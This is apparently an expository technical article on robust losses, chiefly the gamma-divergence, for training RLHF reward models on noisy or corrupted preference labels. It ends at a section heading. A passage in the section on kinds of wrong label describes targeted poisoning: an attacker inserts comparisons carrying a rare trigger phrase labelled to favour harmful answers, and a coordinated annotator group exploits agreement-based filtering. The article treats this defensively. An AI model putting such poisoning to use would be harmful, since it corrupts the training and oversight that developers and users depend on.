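# Gamma-divergence and related robust losses against corrupted preference labels in reward model training

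## Reward models, preference labels and how labels go wrong

A reward model is a machine learning model that gives an answer a numerical score. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the model learns to give that one the higher score. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many developers use to adapt chatbots to what people want. People cannot grade every answer that a language model writes during training, so the reward model grades them instead, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. If the reward model has learned something false about what people prefer, the language model will tend to learn it too.

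Large sets of comparisons contain wrong labels. An annotator (a person who compares answers for the dataset) may hit the wrong button or judge by length instead of content, and someone with access to the data may change labels on purpose. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly bad data, offers several remedies. One is to fit the model using the gamma-divergence, which gives little weight to observations that are improbable under the model. Whether such a remedy suits reward models depends on how they learn from a label and on what kinds of labeling errors the data contain.

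### From a comparison to a score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons. Two different language models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators independently compared the answers. Each annotator chose one of six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The team averaged the three grades that were closest together, or dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. They also excluded comparisons that averaged to a tie from reward model training.

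HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022 and researchers still use for experiments, had much looser quality control. Whether quality control is strict or loose, the usual training method needs only a prompt, an answer labelled better and an answer labelled worse.

To learn from such a record, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

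P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. Zhao also stresses that the rule is a convenient approximation, since real labels reflect fatigue, ambiguity and differences in values as well as quality.

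The margin m of a comparison is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other. A positive margin means that the reward model agrees with the label, and a negative margin means that it disagrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives the observed label a probability of σ(m). Log loss, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

L(m) = −log σ(m).

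Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average log loss over all comparisons. This is logistic regression on score differences. A typical reward model runs the prompt and answer through a language model, which turns them into a long list of numbers h, and computes the score as a weighted sum w·h. The margin is then w·(h_better − h_worse), as in an ordinary logistic regression whose input is h_better − h_worse. The main difference from ordinary logistic regression is that training usually adjusts the language model too, so the inputs change during training.

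Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that minimising log loss brings the model's preference probabilities as close as possible to those in the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the comparisons are clean, plentiful and consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, a flexible enough reward model recovers the true preference probabilities. If the comparisons are corrupt, training pulls the model towards the corrupted probabilities instead.

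### The pull of a single label

Training moves the parameters in small steps, and the slope of the loss determines how far one comparison moves them. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

dL/dm = −σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters θ is −σ(−m) ∇θ m. The factor ∇θ m gives the direction in which the margin grows fastest. The factor σ(−m), the gradient weight, scales the comparison's update in that direction and equals the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite label.

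| Margin m | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Log loss | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

This weighting makes sense when labels are correct, because the model has little left to learn from a comparison it already ranks confidently and a lot to learn from one it ranks the wrong way round. But the same rule gives a wrong label a large weight when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly. If the reward model gives the better of two answers a lead of 4 but the annotator chose the worse one, the margin is −4 and the gradient weight is 0.98. A correct label on the same pair would have a weight of 0.018, so it takes about 55 correct labels to offset the wrong one.

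Under log loss, a label's weight in the gradient never exceeds 1, so log loss is milder than squared error, under which an outlier's influence grows without limit. But the weight doesn't fall for labels to which the model assigns a very low probability, so these labels keep their full influence. Early in training, when all margins are near zero, every label has a weight of about 0.5 and nothing yet distinguishes the wrong ones.

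### The link to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Its implicit reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to an answer divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. Substituting this reward for r leaves the log loss and its weight σ(−m) unchanged. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types of reward model from the same language models on the same data. On unseen comparisons from the training dataset, separate reward models ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly and implicit ones 64.6%, but on mathematics and code the implicit ones did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. Razin and colleagues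 attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to heavier reliance on the particular words in an answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the derivation of DPO also assumes that the ideal language model would rank the preferred answer higher, which can fail if the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough. Results on DPO are therefore relevant to separate reward models, because the loss treats a wrong label in the same way, but they do not establish how a separate reward model would respond.

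### Four kinds of wrong label

The contamination ratio ε is the share of the data that does not come from the distribution one wants to learn. If P is the distribution of honest, careful comparisons and Q the distribution of bad ones, the dataset follows (1 − ε)P + εQ. If 500 of 10,000 comparisons are bad, ε is 0.05. The share of wrong labels can differ from ε, because all the labels from an annotator who tosses a coin on every pair count as contamination, although about half of them will be right. The ratio also does not specify Q, which is very different for a careless annotator than for a clever attacker.

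A **random flip** reverses a label with the same probability regardless of what the answers contain. A misclick is the plainest example, and people are bad at catching such mistakes afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants choose between AI answers and then, on a fifth of the trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not notice in 91% of those trials, and many justified a choice they had not made. Random flips shrink the majority for the preferred answer but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. If 90% of careful annotators prefer answer A and one label in ten flips, 82% of the labels still favour A.

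**Systematic errors.** The probability or direction of a systematic error depends on features of the answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests this kind of error by reversing labels according to length so that shorter answers tended to win. In real data, the bias may well favour longer answers. Zhao gives the example of annotators who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model can learn from these labels that length itself is good. One reward model that Wang and colleagues trained picked the right answer in 84.6% of cases when both answers were concise, but in only 59.8% when the wrong answer was long-winded. This shows how much a surface feature can affect the scores, though it does not prove that the labels were wrong.

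Annotators can make systematic errors without bad intent, and adding more annotators may not correct them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions may shift their judgements in the same direction, in which case combining their labels would not remove the shift. This effect is still a hypothesis and has not yet been measured.

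Annotators can also coordinate their preferences. Suppose three of the five people judging a pair belong to a group that always favours the answer praising a certain company. They outvote the other two. The filter in HelpSteer3-Preference would make this worse because it keeps the three grades closest together, so it would retain the group's grades and discard the honest ones as outliers. Quality control that rewards agreement protects against independent mistakes, but a coordinated group can exploit it.

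**Targeted poisoning.** Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lists malicious changes to existing labels as a source of noise, alongside distracted annotators. An attacker can also concentrate the damage on particular prompts. Suppose an attacker adds 200 comparisons to a set of 100,000, and each added comparison has the same rare phrase in its prompt and a label favouring the harmful answer. The contamination ratio is only 0.002, but nearly every label is wrong among prompts with that phrase. Unlike coordinated annotators, who can only label the pairs they are given, this attacker chooses the pairs and may also write the answers.

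### How often annotators agree

Nobody can measure ε directly from a dataset, because the true labels are unknown. The closest measure is how often two annotators agree. Annotators who chose by tossing coins would agree half the time, so agreement near 50% means the labels reflect almost no shared judgement.

Agreement between annotators varies considerably with the material. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 pairs. *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, reports an average of 57.6% for three annotators, two of whom agreed only 49.1% of the time. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and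 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Wu found that new participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between the original researchers and their annotators.

Some published agreement figures look much better. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but they calculated it after removing outlying grades and comparisons with large disagreements. This figure applies to the filtered dataset and is a poor guide to how often the annotators originally disagreed.

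Estimating an error rate from agreement requires assumptions. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently with the same probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 70% would then correspond to an e of about 0.18. A majority vote of three would cut that to about 0.09, which is one reason to collect several judgements per pair. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts compare each pair of AI research reports and kept the majority's choice. These assumptions can fail, because some disagreement reflects real differences in taste rather than error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3. Errors that annotators share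 also raise agreement, so the rate can be high even when labels are distorted by a systematic bias or a coordinated group.

Automated estimates vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for likely label errors, on several datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF but less than 4% of HelpSteer, the first dataset in the NVIDIA series. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite an estimate that often 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern datasets are corrupt or inconsistent. A flagged label is not necessarily wrong, so these figures are rough at best, but they suggest that a robust loss may have to handle far more than occasional labeling errors.

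The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs they fall on. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing those on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated it. The gradient weight describes the pull of one label, and the joint effect of many can be quite different. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no method could undo flips on close calls. This is a problem for any loss that works by ignoring improbable labels, because a wrong label on a close call does not look improbable. Can such a loss protect a reward model against random flips, and also against systematic errors, coordinated annotators and targeted poisoning?

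## The gamma-divergence and how it reduces the weight of outliers

The gamma-divergence applies to any statistical model that assigns probabilities to observations. It is easiest to understand when the observations are plain numbers. Preference labels, which have only two possible values, need further discussion.

### Why one outlier can dominate maximum likelihood

Let p_θ(x) be the density that a model with parameters θ gives to an observation x. Maximum likelihood fits the model by choosing the θ with the highest average of log p_θ(x_i) over the observations x_1, …, x_n. Training a reward model on log loss is one example. As in that case, maximum likelihood with plentiful data minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data density g to the model:

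KL(g, p_θ) = ∫ g(x) log g(x) dx − ∫ g(x) log p_θ(x) dx.

The first integral does not depend on θ, and the average of log p_θ(x_i) estimates the second.

Maximum likelihood is sensitive to outliers because its loss, −log p_θ(x), grows without limit as p_θ(x) approaches zero. In a normal model with mean θ and variance 1, the loss on an observation x is (x − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the loss is 2 at a distance of 2 and 5,000 at a distance of 100. Moving θ towards one very distant observation can therefore lower the loss on that observation by more than it raises the loss on all the others combined. The total loss is smallest when θ is the sample mean. If 99 observations average 0 and a typing error turns the hundredth into 1,000, the estimate is 10, and the fitted model gives almost no density to any of the 99 good observations. *Minimum Gamma Divergence for Regression and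 Classification Problems* (Eguchi, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, to any normal distribution is infinite.

### Definition and weights

The gamma-divergence replaces the logarithm of the model density with a power of it:

D_γ(g, p_θ) = 1/(γ(1+γ)) · log ∫ g(x)^(1+γ) dx − (1/γ) · log ∫ g(x) p_θ(x)^γ dx + 1/(1+γ) · log ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+γ) dx.

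Here γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The first term depends only on the data distribution, so it does not affect the fit. The second term favors models with high density where the data lie. Without the third term, a model could improve its fit just by concentrating its density in a narrow spike. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, implies that the whole expression is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions are the same.

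Jones, Hjort and colleagues (2000) studied this divergence in *A comparison of related density-based minimum divergence estimators* and found that fitting with it is equivalent to a method Windham proposed in 1995 from a different starting point. The name and the main robustness result come from *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination* (Fujisawa and Eguchi, 2008).

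To fit a model to data, one replaces the integral over g with an average over the observations and minimises

L_γ(θ) = −(1/γ) · log[(1/n) Σ p_θ(x_i)^γ] + 1/(1+γ) · log ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+γ) dx.

An observation with almost no density under the model adds almost nothing to the sum. Moving it further away changes the loss very little, whereas under maximum likelihood the loss would keep growing. As γ approaches zero, p^γ behaves like 1 + γ log p and the loss reduces to the average of −log p_θ(x_i), which is the maximum likelihood loss.

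The weights appear when the derivative of the loss is set to zero. Write u_θ(x) for the derivative of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ. Statisticians call it the score, but it has nothing to do with the score of an answer. The derivative of p_θ(x)^γ is γ p_θ(x)^γ u_θ(x), which gives

Σ w_i u_θ(x_i) = ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+γ) u_θ(x) dx / ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+γ) dx, where w_i = p_θ(x_i)^γ / Σ_j p_θ(x_j)^γ.

Each observation counts in proportion to its model density raised to the power γ. The right-hand side is the average value the left-hand side would have if the data came from p_θ, so the weighting does not bias the estimate when the data are clean. Under maximum likelihood, every w_i equals 1/n and the right-hand side is zero.

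The weights and θ depend on each other, so the usual algorithm computes the weights at the current estimate of θ, refits the model with those weights, and repeats. Kawashima and Fujisawa (2016), in *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence*, proved for their version of this algorithm that the loss never rises from one round to the next.

### A distant outlier and a near one

Suppose that 90% of the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the other 10% all equal 8. We want to recover the mean of the clean data using a normal model with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The sample mean is 0.8.

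In this model the right-hand side of the equation is zero by symmetry, so the estimate is a weighted average of the data with weights proportional to exp(−γ(x_i − θ)²/2). Suppose γ = 0.5 and the starting estimate is the sample mean, θ = 0.8. An observation at 8 then has a weight of 0.000002, compared with 1 for an observation at 0.8, and the weighted average is 0.27. Recalculating the weights at each new estimate gives 0.09, then 0.03, and the estimate eventually settles about 0.0000002 above zero. At θ = 0 the weight of each outlier is exp(−0.5 × 64/2) = exp(−16), about one ten-millionth.

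If the same 10% are at 1.5 instead of 8, their weight at θ = 0 is exp(−0.5 × 2.25/2), or about 0.57, the same as for a clean observation at 1.5. They therefore keep more than half their pull. The sample mean is 0.15, and the gamma estimate is slightly worse at about 0.175, because the weighting cuts the clean data's pull back towards zero to about 54% of what it is under maximum likelihood, while the outliers keep 57% of theirs.

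### Influence functions and redescending estimators

The influence function describes this dependence on distance. Mix a small share ε of contamination at a single point z into clean data with true parameter θ, and let θ_ε be the resulting estimate from unlimited data. Then

IF(z) = lim (θ_ε − θ)/ε as ε → 0.

The influence function of the sample mean is IF(z) = z − θ, which has no upper limit. For the gamma-divergence estimate of the mean of a normal distribution with true mean 0 and variance 1, it is (1+γ)^(3/2) · z · exp(−γz²/2).

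| Position of the outlier, z | Weight, γ = 0.5 | Influence on the sample mean | Influence on the median | Influence on the gamma estimate, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.0000001 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.000002 |

An estimator is redescending if an outlier's influence on it falls to zero as the outlier moves farther away. The gamma estimate has this property, while the median only bounds the influence. An outlier affects the gamma estimate most at a distance of 1/√γ, which is 1.41 for γ = 0.5, so the near outliers at 1.5 were close to the most damaging distance.

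*On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (2020) points out that an estimator's bias is roughly proportional to its influence function only when ε is small. For example, with 10% of the data at 8, the median moves to 0.14, close to the 0.125 that its influence function predicts. With 40% at 8, it moves to 0.97, almost twice the prediction for that share. The gamma estimate with γ = 0.5 stays within about 0.000001 of zero in both cases. Fujisawa (2019), in *Robust Statistics via Gamma-Divergence*, argues that statisticians relied on substitutes such as the influence function because the bias itself was hard to analyse, and that this left the problem of large shares of outliers open for more than 25 years.

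### Comparison with the density power divergence

Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones introduced the density power divergence in 1998. In the same notation, it is

D_DP(g, p_θ) = (1/γ) ∫ g^(1+γ) dx − ((1+γ)/γ) ∫ g p_θ^γ dx + ∫ p_θ^(1+γ) dx.

It contains the same three integrals as the gamma-divergence, without the logarithms. Its estimating equation is

(1/n) Σ p_θ(x_i)^γ u_θ(x_i) = ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+γ) u_θ(x) dx.

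The density power divergence also uses powers of the model density as weights, but does not divide them by their total. When the model is a normal distribution with known variance, the right-hand sides of both estimating equations are zero, so the two estimates coincide. The division matters when the variance is also unknown. If a share ε of the data is so distant that its weight is practically zero, the left-hand side of the equation for the density power divergence is multiplied by 1 − ε while the right-hand side stays the same, so the variance estimate has to change to restore the balance. With γ = 0.5 and a true variance of 1, the estimate rises to 1.08 if 10% of the data are distant outliers and to 1.34 if 30% are. The gamma estimate remains at 1 because the factor 1 − ε appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weights and cancels. Fujisawa (2013), in *Normalized estimating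 equation for robust parameter estimation*, proved under mild conditions that normalised equations keep the bias close to zero even when there are many outliers, and used examples to show that equations without normalisation may not.

In *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, Kanamori and Fujisawa (2018) studied a large class that they call Hölder divergences. A function φ of the ratio ∫ g p_θ^γ / ∫ p_θ^(1+γ) defines each member, and none of the resulting estimates depends in substance on the units of measurement. They proved that a member redescends if and only if φ″(1) = −γ(1+γ). The gamma-divergence has φ(z) = −z^(1+γ), which meets this condition. The density power divergence has φ(z) = γ − (1+γ)z, whose second derivative is zero, so it does not redescend. Other members also meet the condition, but of those that do, only the gamma-divergence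 extends to regression.

The theorem requires the model density and p_θ^γ u_θ to fall to zero far from the centre. The loss must also have a well-defined curvature at the true parameter, and the integral ∫ p_θ^(1+γ) u_θ must be nonzero for some θ. The last condition excludes the normal mean with known variance, where both estimates redescend because they are the same. Kobayashi (2025), in *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation*, found a similar result for another class that contains both divergences. In that class, only the gamma-divergence redescends if the model density and its product with u_θ fall to zero fast enough far from the centre.

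Jones and colleagues concluded that the two methods have quite similar efficiency and robustness overall. The gamma-divergence has the clearest advantage when a large share of the data is contaminated.

### Heavy contamination and the tail condition

Fujisawa and Eguchi showed that the bias of the gamma estimate can be small even when ε is large. With a contamination ratio of ε, the data density is

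g(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x),

where q is the density of the bad data and the model with the true parameter θ* reproduces the clean density p. Only the second term of the gamma-divergence combines the data with the model, and its integral splits in two:

∫ g p_θ^γ dx = (1 − ε) ∫ p p_θ^γ dx + ε ν(θ), where ν(θ) = ∫ q p_θ^γ dx.

The quantity ν(θ) measures how much the contamination overlaps with the model. **Suppose that this overlap is close to zero.** The second part then drops out, and the logarithm turns the factor 1 − ε into a separate term:

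D_γ(g, p_θ) ≈ D_γ(p, p_θ) − (1/γ) log(1 − ε) + terms that do not depend on θ.

The share of contamination only adds a constant to the loss, so the best θ is approximately the one that clean data would give. This argument does not require ε to be small, but it fails for the density power divergence, because that has no logarithm to separate the factor 1 − ε from the integral it multiplies. Fujisawa and Eguchi also proved that, under some conditions, the gamma-divergence and relabelled versions of it are the only measures of this kind that behave this way.

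The assumption in bold is the tail condition, which requires the contamination to lie where the target model has little density. If ten per cent of the data are contaminated, the condition holds when the bad points are at 8 but not when they are at 1.5. It depends on where the bad data lie, not on how many there are, what caused them or how wrong they are. For preference labels, the condition is that the correct model gives the wrong labels a low probability.

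*Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (Kanamori and Fujisawa, 2013) uses the same reasoning to estimate the share of clean data. It divides the average of p_θ(x_i)^γ over the data by ∫ p_θ^(1+γ), the average expected if all the data were clean. In the example with 10% of the data at 8, the estimate is 0.90, which is correct. With the outliers at 1.5, the estimate is 0.97, so the contamination appears to be less than 3%, because the method can only count outliers that meet the tail condition.

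In regression, where a model predicts an outcome y from an input x, the condition applies to the density of y given x. Kawashima and Fujisawa proved that when the same share of outcomes is contaminated at every input, the error of the approximation is of the same order as the overlap. Their extension to contamination rates that vary with the input covers only models in which the input shifts the distribution of the outcome without changing its shape, so it does not cover models of yes-or-no labels.

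Katayama, Fujisawa and Drton (2018), in *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination*, tested the method on simulated data with 200 observations of 100 variables. The clean values centred on 0, and they replaced up to 25% of each variable's values with outliers around 10, or half around 10 and half around −10. With γ set to 0.3 or 0.5, the method estimated how the variables vary together much more accurately than six established alternatives. They also used the estimates to infer which variables depend directly on each other, and the accuracy of these inferences hardly changed as contamination rose from 5% to 25%. These results strongly support the theory in the setting it describes, since outliers at 10 easily satisfy the tail condition.

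### Lost efficiency and the choice of γ

The weighting makes the estimate less precise even when the data are clean, because it reduces the influence of good observations that lie far from the centre. The table shows how this loss of precision varies with γ for a normal mean with known variance. Efficiency is the variance of the sample mean divided by that of the gamma estimate when there are no outliers.

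| γ | Efficiency on clean data | Largest influence of an outlier | Weight at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | 100% | unlimited | 1 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 2.21 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 65% | 1.72 | 0.01 |

On clean data, the estimator with γ = 0.5 needs about 19% more data to match the precision of the sample mean. With γ = 0.1 it needs almost no extra data but offers less protection. If 10% of the data lie at 8, the estimate is off by 0.04, still far less than the sample mean's error of 0.8. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 suppresses distant outliers more strongly but increases the maximum influence a single outlier can have. Fujisawa and Eguchi showed that the variance also rises with the share of outliers, because fewer observations contribute to the estimate.

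No single value of γ is right for all data, and choosing one from contaminated data is difficult. Picking the value that best predicts held-out data can mislead, because those data also contain outliers and a value can score well under an ordinary loss by predicting them. Kawashima and Fujisawa faced this problem when choosing another setting of their method, so they scored the held-out data with a gamma loss instead. That loss has its own γ, which must be chosen beforehand. Warwick and Jones proposed in 2005 to estimate the total error for each candidate value, using a preliminary robust fit to judge the bias, so the result depends partly on that fit.

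### Several minima and clustered outliers

Log loss is convex for the mean of a normal distribution and for ordinary logistic regression, so any minimum an algorithm finds is the best one. The gamma loss is generally not convex and can have several minima. Kawashima and Fujisawa therefore warn that the starting value matters. Katayama and colleagues started from the median, which is already fairly robust.

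One kind of false minimum occurs when the model also estimates a variance. If an observation lies exactly at the model's mean, the gamma loss falls without limit as the variance shrinks to zero, however many other observations there are. *Statistical Inference based on Bridge Divergences* (2017) gives an example where one observation of about 0.00001 moved the lowest point of the gamma loss to a standard deviation of 0.000013. A sensible local minimum remained at 1.27, and the false minimum disappeared when the observation was removed. The density power divergence gave reasonable estimates with and without that observation. *Unbiased Estimation Equation under f-Separable Bregman Distortion Measures* (2020) describes a similar failure for exponential distributions. Binary labels cannot cause this problem, because their probabilities never exceed 1.

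A cluster of outliers can create a false minimum even if the variance is fixed. In the earlier example, with 90% of the data around 0 and 10% at exactly 8, the loss for γ = 0.5 has its lowest point at 0 and a second, shallower minimum very close to 8. At θ = 8 the outliers have full weight and the clean observations have almost none. The algorithm reaches the correct minimum from any start below about 5.1 and the false one from any start above that. The tail condition holds near θ = 0 but not near θ = 8, so it guarantees that a good minimum exists but doesn't rule out a bad one.

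The second minimum exists because the outliers lie close together. If the same 10% were scattered evenly between −100 and 100, no value of θ would give more than a few of them much weight at once, and there would be no comparable minimum away from zero. Independent mistakes tend to scatter like this, but outliers with a common source may cluster.

A tight enough cluster of outliers can produce the deeper minimum even when it makes up less than half of the data. The clean observations vary, so their average weight at θ = 0 is only 1/√(1+γ), or 0.82 for γ = 0.5, whereas the outliers are identical and each has a weight of 1 at θ = 8. The cluster's minimum becomes deeper once ε exceeds 1/(1 + √(1+γ)), which is 45% for γ = 0.5 and 41% for γ = 1. If the outliers varied as much as the clean data, they would need to make up more than half of the data.

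The threshold falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If each observation consists of d independent numbers with variance 1, the average weight of the clean data is (1+γ)^(−d/2), which shrinks with d because an observation in many dimensions is almost always far from the mean in some of them. With γ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a cluster of identical outliers once the cluster makes up about 12% of the data in ten dimensions, or less than 2% in twenty. With a good starting value, the algorithm may still settle at the correct minimum, even though that minimum is no longer the lowest point of the loss.

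## Synthetic posteriors built on the gamma-divergence

Minimising the gamma loss gives a single estimate of the parameters θ but no measure of its uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis instead gives a distribution over θ. It starts from a prior π(θ), which describes beliefs about θ before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each θ. The result, called the posterior, is narrower when the data determine θ more precisely. But a single observation with almost no density under some θ can nearly rule out that θ, so the ordinary posterior is as sensitive to outliers as maximum likelihood. A synthetic posterior avoids this by using a robust loss in place of the log-likelihood.

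### Bayes' rule with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argued that beliefs can be updated with any loss l that connects the parameters to the data:

π(θ | x_1, …, x_n) ∝ π(θ) · exp(−w Σ l(θ, x_i)).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and w is a positive number that scales the loss. With l = −log p_θ(x) and w = 1, the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule. The main argument for the formula is coherence, which means that using two observations together must give the same posterior as using one after the other. Bissiri and colleagues proved that coherence and a few milder assumptions, such as that a constant loss leaves the prior unchanged, allow only this exponential form.

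The posterior describes beliefs about the θ that minimises the average loss over the distribution the data come from, which can exist even if the model is wrong. Onizuka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Robust Bayesian graphical modeling using γ-divergence*, note that a 95% interval from a gamma-based posterior therefore refers to the θ with the smallest gamma-divergence from the data. If the tail condition holds, this θ is close to the one that clean data would give. Otherwise, the interval can be narrow and in the wrong place. The posterior also does not give the probability that any particular observation is bad, because it contains no model of how errors arise.

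### The synthetic posterior for regression

Hashimoto and Sugasawa (2019), in *Robust Bayesian Regression with Synthetic Posterior*, applied the idea to linear regression, in which an outcome y_i is a weighted sum of predictors x_i plus normal noise. Their posterior is

π_γ(β, σ² | data) ∝ π(β, σ²) · exp{(n/γ) · log[(1/n) Σ (f_i / ‖f‖)^γ]}, where ‖f‖ = (∫ f(t)^(1+γ) dt)^(1/(1+γ)).

Here β contains the regression coefficients, σ² is the noise variance and f_i is the model's density at y_i. The expression in braces is −n times the gamma loss. As γ approaches zero, the gamma loss approaches the maximum likelihood loss, so the synthetic posterior approaches the ordinary one.

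To show what happens to outliers, Hashimoto and Sugasawa let some outcomes go to infinity while the parameters stay within a bounded region. The density of each such outcome then goes to zero for all allowed parameters, and its term drops out of the sum. The bounded region prevents the fit from following a cluster of outliers. The factor n still counts the outliers, so with 60 clean observations and 40 distant outliers, the posterior is as narrow as if there were 100 clean observations.

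This posterior is not coherent in the sense above, because its loss is the logarithm of an average, not a sum over observations. With a single observation, the expression in braces reduces to log f_1 − log ‖f‖. If the noise variance is known, the second term is constant, so adding observations one at a time would give the ordinary posterior with no robustness, because the robustness comes from weighting observations relative to each other. In 2020, Nakagawa and Hashimoto proposed a transformed version whose loss is a sum, which restores coherence.

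### Drawing from the posterior

The formula has no simple form to sample from, and standard methods that propose random moves may reject nearly all of them. Hashimoto and Sugasawa use a weighted bootstrap instead. It works as follows:

1. Draw random positive weights for the n observations that add up to n.
2. Minimise the gamma loss with each observation's term multiplied by its random weight, and include the prior as a penalty.
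3. Keep the minimiser as one draw, and repeat with new weights.

The second step uses a slightly modified version of Kawashima and Fujisawa's algorithm. The draws are independent, so they can run in parallel, but each requires a complete fit. For priors that shrink small coefficients towards zero, Hashimoto and Sugasawa alternate these draws with draws of the prior's parameters. In tests with 20 and 40 predictors, successive draws from their method were almost uncorrelated, whereas a gradient-based sampler moved slowly and gave highly correlated draws.

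### Simulation results

Hashimoto and Sugasawa first measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each posterior and the ordinary posterior based on the clean observations alone. When 20% of the observations had errors 20 times as large as normal, the divergence was 4.445 for the ordinary posterior, 0.683 for a model with heavy-tailed t-distributed errors, and 0.297 for the synthetic posterior with γ = 0.2. With 5% of such outliers, strengthening the weighting from γ = 0.2 to γ = 0.5 increased the divergence from 0.172 to 0.313, which was higher than the 0.238 for the t-distribution.

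A second experiment used 100 observations and 20 predictors, only five of which had an effect. The outliers had errors centred on 10 instead of 0. When 20% of the observations were outliers, the synthetic posterior's 95% intervals contained the true coefficients 94.8% or 95.3% of the time, depending on the prior. The ordinary posterior's intervals contained them 96.7% of the time, but only because the outliers had made the intervals very wide.

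In another version, the probability of an outlier depended on one of the predictors. The synthetic posterior's coverage stayed between 93.4% and 95.0%, so errors that depend on the inputs are not a problem in themselves. But these outliers were still ten standard deviations from the regression line, which makes them easy to recognise.

### Posterior robustness

Onizuka and Hashimoto studied Gaussian graphical models, which describe which variables depend directly on each other. They proved that whenever their gamma-based posterior is proper, meaning that its total probability is finite, it converges to the posterior from the other observations alone as the outliers move off to infinity. This property is called posterior robustness. Unlike similar theorems for heavy-tailed models, theirs does not limit the share of outliers.

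The exponential of a robust loss is not a probability model for the data, so a proper prior does not guarantee a proper posterior, and the posterior has to be checked. Onizuka and Hashimoto's sufficient condition allows an exponential prior on the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix but not a Cauchy prior, whose tails are too heavy. They also proved that the ordinary posterior, the t-distribution and the density power divergence lack posterior robustness in this model. Like the redescending property, posterior robustness concerns extreme outliers and gives no guarantee for moderate ones.

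### Ordered categories, the nearest case to preference labels

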